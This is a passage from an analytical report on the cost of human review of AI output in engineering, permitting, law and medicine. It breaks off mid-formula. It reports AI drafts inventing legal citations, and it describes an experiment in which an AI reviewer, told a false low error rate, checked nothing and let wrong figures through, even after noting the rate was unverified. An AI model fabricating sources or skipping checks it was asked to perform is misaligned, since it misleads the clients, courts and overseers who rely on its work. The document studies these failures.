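Excluding the ten hours spent directing the AI, the review takes 50 or 29 hours, a review ratio of 0.33 or 0.19. German fee tables give a similar ratio for checking calculations, 0.23–0.29. If repairing the AI's mistakes takes another 15 hours, the whole job, including the directing, takes 75 or 54 hours, which is 2 or 2.8 times as fast as designing from scratch.

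Most of the saving from software comes from the separate model and the comparison of drawings, which fall from 24 hours to eight. Directing the AI, tracing the load path and doing the hand calculations take 20 hours with or without the software. If those 20 hours can't shrink, the work can get at most 7.5 times faster, even if software does everything else perfectly and instantly.

The engineer would save much less time on an unusual building. If the model and connections took 40 hours each because the engineer had to work them out almost from scratch, the first column would total 116 hours. With 15 hours of repairs, the work would take 131 hours, which is only 1.15 times faster than the original design if that still took 150 hours. An unusual building would normally take longer than that to design, so the true saving could be larger.

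An engineer under pressure might skip building the separate model and checking the connections. With software, that saves 12 hours, or $1,800 at $150 an hour. If a serious error costs $500,000 to fix, skipping these steps loses money on average when more than about one design in 280 contains a serious error that only they would have caught. Geng and colleagues' system got one run in ten wrong. Other checks would catch many of those errors and some would be harmless, but an engineer would need good evidence that fewer than one design in 280 still contained a serious error.

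### Permit offices that check plans with AI

City permit offices also review building plans, and several now have applicants run their plans through AI before submitting them. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes the best-documented test. Applications for small residential buildings there go through two or three rounds of completeness checks, then nearly four rounds of plan review. Each round takes about a month.

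The city ran CivCheck, a commercial tool, on 29 applications that its staff had already screened for completeness. The software found 48 of the 55 problems it was set up to look for, or 87%. The staff had also recorded 35 problems outside the software's scope, so it found 53% of all 90.

CivCheck also checked 57 applications against zoning and building rules. Its verdict matched the reviewers' final decision in 91.7% of checks. In 6.4%, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, or about 1.4 missed corrections per application. These percentages cover all checks, including the many items with nothing wrong. If a fifth of the items were faulty, the software would have missed about a third of the faults.

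Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting has compared permits with and without CivCheck in *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*. Seattle's figures for review times with AI are estimates that assume applicants fix every problem the software finds.

| City and stage | Days without AI | Days with AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, residential permits | 73 | 32.5 | 17 permits without AI, 19 with it |
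| Seattle, completeness checks | 54.5 | 29 | Estimate |
| Seattle, plan review | 161 | 146 | Estimate |

Seattle estimates that the completeness-check stage would fall to eight days if CivCheck could make every check. In Honolulu, the average application needed 7.7 corrections and 1.4 rounds of review with CivCheck, compared with 23.5 corrections and 3.4 rounds without it.

The Honolulu figures probably overstate CivCheck's effect. Applicants chose whether to use the software until September 2026, when it became compulsory for eligible homes (Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting, *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*), and those who tried it early may have been better prepared. The city had also launched a new permit system four months before CivCheck, and Newsday reports that median waits for all building permits fell by 40% after that launch.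 Clariti, which owns CivCheck, advertises a 70% reduction in review times in *Honolulu, HI, Cuts Review Times by 70%*, but the city's own comparison gives 55%.

Even an accurate count of the days a permit takes would not show the cost of review, because most of that time passes in queues or while the applicant makes changes. Neither city has published the hours its staff spend on each plan. Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports that Denver, which has also adopted CivCheck, is paying about $4.6 million over five years for its AI plan review. That is $920,000 a year, enough for six or seven reviewers if each costs the city $140,000. The city hopes to accept 80% of applications in the first round, up from 37%. PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* reports that Denver had cut the time for small-home permits by roughly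 45% before it added the software.

These tools do little of the work an engineer does when reviewing a structure. Seattle classed only two of the 67 building and zoning checks in its CivCheck pilot as structural. One covered general design criteria and the other covered drainage around the foundations, so CivCheck could pass a house without checking whether its beams were strong enough.

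## Court filings with invented citations

Software can also confirm that a cited court decision exists without checking whether it supports the lawyer's argument. AI drafts sometimes cite decisions that don't exist or misstate real ones. If the lawyer signs the draft without checking the citations, the mistakes go to the judge. In the first well-known example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

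### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

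New cases seem to be getting rarer. The database has 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older decisions. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from before 2026, but he had found only 712 by the end of 2025. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

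Most entries involve people who represent themselves. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers: four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Some of these are only warnings. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of lawyers who file AI drafts and the number of unnoticed mistakes are unknown.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT by having each draft 92 legal documents. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and an 87% chance at the higher rate. The models of late 2026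 may well do better, but newer models have not always been more accurate than older ones.

Research tools made for lawyers, which search real cases before answering, also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put their error rate at 17% to 33%. Some lawyers may not realise they are relying on AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited an invented case, which apparently came from an AI answer in a web search.

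### Three lawyers and one brief

In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a 2025 brief that cited authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that one of them was local counsel, a lawyer who handles a case in the local court alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute, so the other two had presumably prepared it. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against the other two but did not sanction him.

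Local counsel could have caught the invented authorities in a few minutes by looking them up. Sparing him may have been fair, but it means a reviewer who gets a draft too late to read it risks little money by letting it through.

Another recent filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist, so looking up the cases to confirm they were real would not have exposed the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the lawyer, after learning of the false quotations, submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not sanctioned.

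Other courts have treated partial corrections more harshly. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, and the lawyers had to pay about $110,000, the largest amount Vaquill found for US lawyers.

The harm can go beyond a fine. Charlotin lists a Georgia criminal case in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented material. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

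### Three checks on each citation

To check a citation, a lawyer has to confirm that the case exists, that any quotation from it is accurate, and that the case supports the point in the brief.

The first check is almost free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. But a missing match doesn't prove that a case is fake. In Liu and colleagues' test set, 132 genuine citations had no match in the free database. A lawyer has to look for those elsewhere, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query.

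Software is also good at comparing quotations with the original text. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95% of the misquotations that Liu and colleagues planted in real briefs. It caught only 53% of wrong page references, largely because free copies of court decisions often lack page numbers.

Checking whether a cited case supports the point is harder. GPT-5 caught 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 41% of its flags, across all types of error, were correct. The researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts from briefs, so false alarms would make up even more of the flags in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, was correct in 76% of its flags but missed more than a third of the errors. Hicks concludes that this check "still takes a careful read".

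The total cost of checking therefore depends mostly on how much the lawyer reads. Suppose a brief takes 20 hours to write without AI and has 30 citations, half of them with quotations. The lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking up each case by hand takes one minute and checking each quotation takes two, so these two checks take an hour in total. Software cuts that hour to 15 minutes, including the time to track down cases it can't find. The review ratio in the table compares the time for all three checks with the 20 hours of writing.

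| What the lawyer reads | Minutes per citation | Total minutes, with software | Cost | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15 | $75 | 0.01 |
| The cited page | 3 | 105 | $525 | 0.09 |
| The relevant part of the decision | 10 | 315 | $1,575 | 0.26 |
| The whole decision | 25 | 765 | $3,825 | 0.64 |

The software saves 45 minutes in every row. That is three-quarters of the time for a lawyer who reads none of the decisions, but only 6% for one who reads them all in full.

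A sensible lawyer would read some cases more closely than others. Reading eight crucial decisions in full and only the cited page of the other 22 would bring the total to 281 minutes. Lawyers can also read cases they already know more quickly, but AI drafts give them fewer chances to do so. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and chose lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited famous ones.

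Even a perfect citation check would miss some of the worst mistakes. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case would notice these errors. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 test of longer legal tasks in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of them.

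### Are the fines high enough?

Reading the relevant part of all 30 decisions costs $1,500. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, skipping the reading would save money unless more than half of the unread briefs led to a fine, and courts almost certainly don't catch that many.

Some lawyers pay far more. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Reading the cited cases is worth the cost if it prevents one such sanction in 26 briefs. But the best reason to read them is that a bad citation could make a client lose, and fines don't measure that loss.

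Skipping the check also leaves the work to other people. *AI Debt* (2026) calls the resulting backlog of corrections "AI debt" and notes that it often falls to someone other than the person who created it. In court, opposing lawyers and judges search for cases that don't exist. The New York order made the lawyer pay for some of that work, but most opponents presumably never recover their costs.

### The verification-value paradox

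Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible.

Yuvaraj's argument starts from two weaknesses of AI: it can't determine whether its statements are true, and it doesn't show how it reached them. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so they must check everything. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that mistakes become more serious as people trust AI more, which makes checking more important. He calls the paradox a hypothesis.

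A practising lawyer's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), argues that the paper has no fresh evidence and that firms adopt AI to save time on parts of a case, not on everything. The paper's argument also has a gap, because a more important check isn't necessarily a longer one. Reading 30 decisions takes the same time whether the AI wrote the brief in one minute or ten, so faster drafting doesn't by itself make checking slower. Checking limits how much time AI can save, but it needn't cancel the saving. In the example, a lawyer who reads the relevant part of every decision could still save up to 74% of the 20 hours, minus any time spent on corrections.

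Yuvaraj's argument about the duty to check everything is stronger. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' association, lets lawyers check less if earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers rarely know how often a tool fails on a particular task, and the models keep changing. Without that evidence, lawyers have to check everything or take a significant risk.

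### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI in legal work, gave law students realistic tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality. The time saving was modest, averaging 22% according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

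Later tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work. AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many invented facts or cases as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

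These times include whatever checking the students did, but students don't risk losing a client or a licence. If they skipped the careful reading, the trials overstate what a practising lawyer would save. On the 20-hour brief, a 22% saving is 264 minutes, less than the 315 minutes needed to check the citations and read the relevant part of each decision. The paradox would then hold, and the lawyer would be slightly worse off. The newer gains, if they came entirely from speed, would save 28% to 58% of the time, or about 330 to 700 minutes, which is enough for the 315-minute check but not for reading every decision in full.

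The brief is a hard test, though, because contracts and many client letters cite few cases. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Experience probably matters too. One of the researchers behind the second trial writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

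AI can also speed up checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial on debt cases in which the defendant never responded. People who reviewed these cases with an AI tool that highlighted and cited passages were faster and more accurate. The paper also describes an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which AI highlights in a legal complaint cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time, perhaps because a summary is one more text to check.

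### Don't lawyers check everything already?

Good lawyers already check their own and their junior colleagues' work, so much of the cost that worries Yuvaraj isn't new. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, advises lawyers to treat an AI document like a draft from a clerk on their first day. A check that a human draft would also need is not an extra cost of using AI.

This is a strong reply, because reading cases is a large part of writing a brief by hand. If the lawyer spends 25 minutes on each of the 30 decisions, reading takes 750 of the 1,200 minutes. With an AI draft, the lawyer does this reading afterwards. Even with the strictest check in the table, the draft saves up to 435 minutes, or 36%, because the lawyer doesn't have to find the cases or write the text.

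The comparison with junior colleagues is less convincing. A partner who spends an hour on an associate's brief doesn't normally reread all 30 decisions, because the associate has read them and could lose their job for inventing one. If the partner spends the same hour on an AI draft, perhaps nobody has read the cases. Adding the 315-minute check brings the review to more than six hours. That is far less than the 21 hours the associate and partner would have spent, but six times as long as the partner's usual review.

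The software that Liu and colleagues tested also found more than ten citation typos in briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT existed. But a typo usually does far less harm than an invented case.

### Who gets paid for checking

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they work. Ernie the Attorney explains that they can bill for time spent giving the AI information and reviewing its drafts, but not for the time the AI saved. According to 2Civility, they usually may not charge clients for learning to use a tool they will need regularly.

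Suppose the 20-hour brief takes ten hours with AI: one to instruct it, just over five to check the citations, and the rest to improve the argument and fix mistakes. Skipping the reading would save five of those hours. The table compares billing at $300 an hour with a fixed fee of $6,000.

| | No AI (20 hours) | AI, cases read (10 hours) | AI, cases not read (5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays, hourly billing | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
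| Client pays, fixed fee | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Firm earns per hour, fixed fee | $300 | $600 | $1,200 |

With hourly billing, the client gets the whole saving. The firm loses $3,000 in fees unless it can bill the ten hours to another client, so it has little reason to use AI. But it is paid for reading the cases, and may be tempted to read more than the client needs.

With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, so it has an incentive to use AI but also to skip reading the cases. The client pays the same $6,000 either way and probably can't tell whether anyone read them.

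The ABA's guidance only partly limits this. McGuireWoods, a law firm, takes it to mean that lawyers may not be able to charge their usual flat fee if AI saved them a lot of time. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, stresses that the rule about hours applies only to lawyers who have agreed to bill by the hour.

Competition could lower fixed fees, but it could also lead firms to stop checking. If rivals who don't read the cases offer the brief for $1,500, a firm that matches their price gets paid for five hours. It then has to read the cases for free or stop reading them too.

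## How checking changes as AI errors become rarer

Review can take less time as AI errors become rarer. A lawyer, for example, has less reason to read every cited case once the AI almost never invents one. But a reviewer who finds no errors for weeks may also stop checking carefully, and the employer or client may not notice. Whether the cost of review falls without an increase in harm depends largely on how much damage an error does and who bears the loss.

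### Checking as a search

Lijo models checking as a search for one hidden error, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within R minutes is

1 − exp(−R/k),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x. If k is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within 15. Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before.

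A sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it saves. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, an error takes F minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and it costs L minutes to undo later if it escapes. Finding an error then saves L − F minutes. The first minute of checking has a chance of about q/k of finding one, so it saves q(L − F)/k minutes on average. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is above

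k / (L − F).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to undo later. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer drafts than that contain an error, the reviewer should use them unchecked. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

R = k × ln(q / threshold).

A draft is worth about 12 minutes of checking if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. The table applies the formula to other error rates, and its last column adds up checking, repairs and later losses.

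| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.6 |

The number of escaped errors stays level in the first four rows because the reviewer always stops when 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error. At that point, another minute of checking costs as much as it saves. Drafts from a better AI reach that point sooner, which saves the reviewer time, but clients get work with fewer errors only once the AI is so good that the reviewer no longer checks at all.

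Review takes little time at a 1% error rate in this example only because a missed error wastes ten hours. If it wasted 100 hours, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.08%, and the same draft would warrant 12 minutes of review. If an error would kill someone, and a death is valued at $10 million, the loss equals about 4 million minutes of work at $150 an hour, and the threshold falls to one error in 800,000 drafts. Even if only one draft in 1,000 contained such an error, each draft would warrant 33 minutes of checking.

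The total amount of review also depends on how many drafts arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI drafting. If review misses errors in the same share of drafts, 2.7 times as many drafts will get through with errors. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Rising volume is mainly a problem for courts and patent offices, where anyone can submit documents, and less so for a hospital with a steady number of patients.

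### Trusting the AI too much

Lijo's formula is useful only to a reviewer who knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The extra missed errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, even after counting the time saved on checking. A reviewer who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

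Lijo tested how the error rate an AI reviewer is told affects its checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, after reading that looking up a figure took three minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, though the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he gave it the true rate, none of the finished briefs did. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews Sonnet noted that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

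The experiment supports the model only in part. Sonnet checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but it nearly always looked up all nine figures or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Looking up all nine figures caught every error, so Lijo could not test whether the number of missed errors stays level. The results may not carry over to people, who get tired and don't have the cost of an error written into their instructions.

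A reviewer who trusts the AI too much may never find out, because learning its true error rate requires checking its work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine can stay unsure whether it is better than they are. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors to show that an AI's error rate is below Lijo's 0.85% threshold.

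### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

Lijo's reviewer counts the whole loss from an escaped error as their own, but an employee usually doesn't. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the 600-minute loss, the threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 5/50, or 10%. At an error rate of 9%, this reviewer checks nothing, and 90 errors per 1,000 drafts escape instead of 8.5. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a slight improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from checking its output to accepting it unread.

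An employer could try to solve this by paying for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that such pay becomes very expensive as AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of effort, which the reviewer values at $25, and catches 80% of errors. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus for each draft that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct draft from 90% to 98%. The reviewer therefore gains 8% of the bonus, on average, by checking, so the bonus must be at least $25 / 0.08, or about $313, to make checking worthwhile.

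| AI error rate | Correct drafts without checking | Correct drafts with checking | Bonus needed per correct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | $313 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | $3,125 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.98% | $31,250 |

The employer pays the bonus on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft is correct whether or not anyone checked it. Spot checks don't solve the problem, because a random sample of the reviewer's work also contains few AI errors. Yin and colleagues show that a more complicated bonus could grow more slowly than the one in the table, but that any bonus based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as AI errors become rarer.

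This proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so it covers bonuses but not fines. That matters a great deal in licensed professions, where malpractice claims and the loss of a licence work roughly like fines. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of $3,125 for each escaped error also makes the check worthwhile, and a reviewer who checks pays only $6.25 per draft on average. At 0.1%, the fine has to be $31,250, but the average payment is still $6.25.

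A fine works only if someone discovers the error and the reviewer can pay it. If an insurer pays instead, the reviewer has less to fear. Fines can also be too small to make careful checking worthwhile, as many fines for invented citations are.

Lijo reaches a different conclusion from Bastani and Cachon about whether better AI makes review cheaper because they start from different assumptions. Lijo calculates how much checking is worthwhile for someone who bears the whole loss from an error. Bastani and Cachon calculate what an employer must pay to get a given amount of checking when the employer bears the loss and can't see the reviewer's effort. The bonus this requires rises as errors become rarer. If those rare errors cause only small losses, the employer should let the reviewer stop checking, and the rising bonus doesn't matter. The rising bonus is a serious problem when errors are rare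 but cause very large losses, as in structural engineering and much of medicine.

### Planted errors and other remedies

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of drafts and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not in which drafts, and so has to check every draft.

Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of drafts and the ten-minute check again catches 80% of them. A reviewer who does the check then has a 4% chance per draft of catching a planted error and earning the bonus, so a bonus of $625 covers the $25 of effort. The employer also pays an average of $25 per draft, and this stays the same as the AI improves. With the bonus for correct drafts, the employer would pay about $3,100 per draft at a 1% error rate.

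Researchers have already planted errors in clinical drafts to measure how many of them doctors miss, but planting them in everyday work is riskier. In this example, reviewers would miss the planted error in 1% of drafts, as many errors as the AI makes on its own. Software would have to remove the missed ones before anyone used the draft. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected.

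The scheme was tested only in simulations, where it cut the cost of collecting accurate data by about 70% to 80%. The simulated reviewers put in exactly as much effort as the formula predicts, so the saving with real reviewers could be much smaller.

Another way to avoid the paradox is to observe reviewers' effort directly. Software can record which pages a reviewer opened and for how long. This would expose someone who approves a 40-page report in five seconds, but not someone who leaves it open without reading it. In an essay on AI at work, Fahn and Li recommend promoting people for catching subtle errors, since firms mostly reward employees for the documents they produce.

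According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. They also warn that a company may reasonably choose to rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

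Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people work harder with a less reliable AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them how accurate theirs was. He paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

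| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. Those with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the gap is better explained by extra effort with the weaker AI than by laziness with the better one.

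The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is limited. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same experiment. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs differently, for example as performing "well" or "very well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

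Lijo's model leaves out this kind of harm, because the reviewer in it never introduces an error into a correct draft. The danger grows as AI improves, since there are more correct drafts to make worse. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer fixes half of those, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about one in 200 correct drafts.

### Radiologists and rare errors

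Radiologists often accept wrong advice from AI, even on images they could have judged correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

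Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

A smaller study found that experience gave more protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

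These experiments measure automation bias, but they don't test what happens when errors are rare. In Dratsch's study, the AI's suggestion was wrong in almost a third of the later cases, far more often than a good AI's would be. If errors were rarer, radiologists would presumably trust the AI more and miss a larger share of its errors, but the experiment can't show this.

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people searching images often miss items that seldom appear. Naito argues that people reviewing AI output are likewise more apt to miss errors when errors are rare. If so, Lijo's assumption that an error always takes the same average time to find is too optimistic. If that time doubled to ten minutes as errors became rarer, the threshold would rise to 1.7%, and a reviewer who did everything right would let through 17 errors per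 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5.

Time pressure has a similar effect on patent examiners. Naito cites a study of promotions that left examiners with fewer hours per application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example of nominal review in a licensed profession comes from the US health insurer Cigna and doesn't involve generative AI. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. It compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis codes, and doctors employed by Cigna then signed off on the denials. According to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, ProPublica found that the doctors had denied more than 300,000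 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 at a time.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take a doctor 100 hours, which costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. Opening each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. The incentives were also worse than in Bastani and Cachon's model, where the employer wants the reviewer to catch errors. When a patient doesn't appeal a wrong denial, the patient bears the loss and the insurer saves money.

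Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it created the system to pay claims for certain routine screenings faster. The company later told a court that lawsuits over PxDx rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to one of those lawsuits, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

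That lawsuit, which patients filed in California in 2023, has moved slowly. In late March 2025, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. The *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and wanted more time. The judge had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

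### Fewer people who know how to review

Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked use of AI to spread, even if it is harmful overall, because a company that skips checking keeps the savings while much of the harm falls on other people. In their economic model, computing power keeps making automation cheaper, but the cost of checking can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time.

Suppose 1% of drafts contain an error, each escaped error does 100 hours of damage, and the company bears a tenth of that damage. Under Lijo's formula, the company checks each draft for 0.8 minutes, compared with 12.4 if it bore all the damage, and lets through about ten times as many errors. The shorter check saves the company 11.6 minutes per draft but adds, on average, about five minutes of damage for it and 41 for clients and others.

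Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the number of people who can review work. Professionals learn to judge work by doing routine tasks for years, and AI takes over those tasks first. Meanwhile, experienced staff use their knowledge to help train the AI. Companies may end up with people who set the goals, machines that do the work, and a shrinking group of overworked experts who sign off on the results.

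The decline in the number of reviewers is a model's prediction and has not been observed. It would matter because the least experienced readers in the radiology experiments were the most easily misled. Bavaria requires ten years of relevant experience before an engineer may check other people's designs. If AI takes over the ordinary calculations, young engineers will have fewer chances to gain that experience.

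Existing reviewers could also lose their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from AI failures in the cases they work on actively and forgets a little with every case they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must actively work on a share of cases equal to

g / (ap + g),

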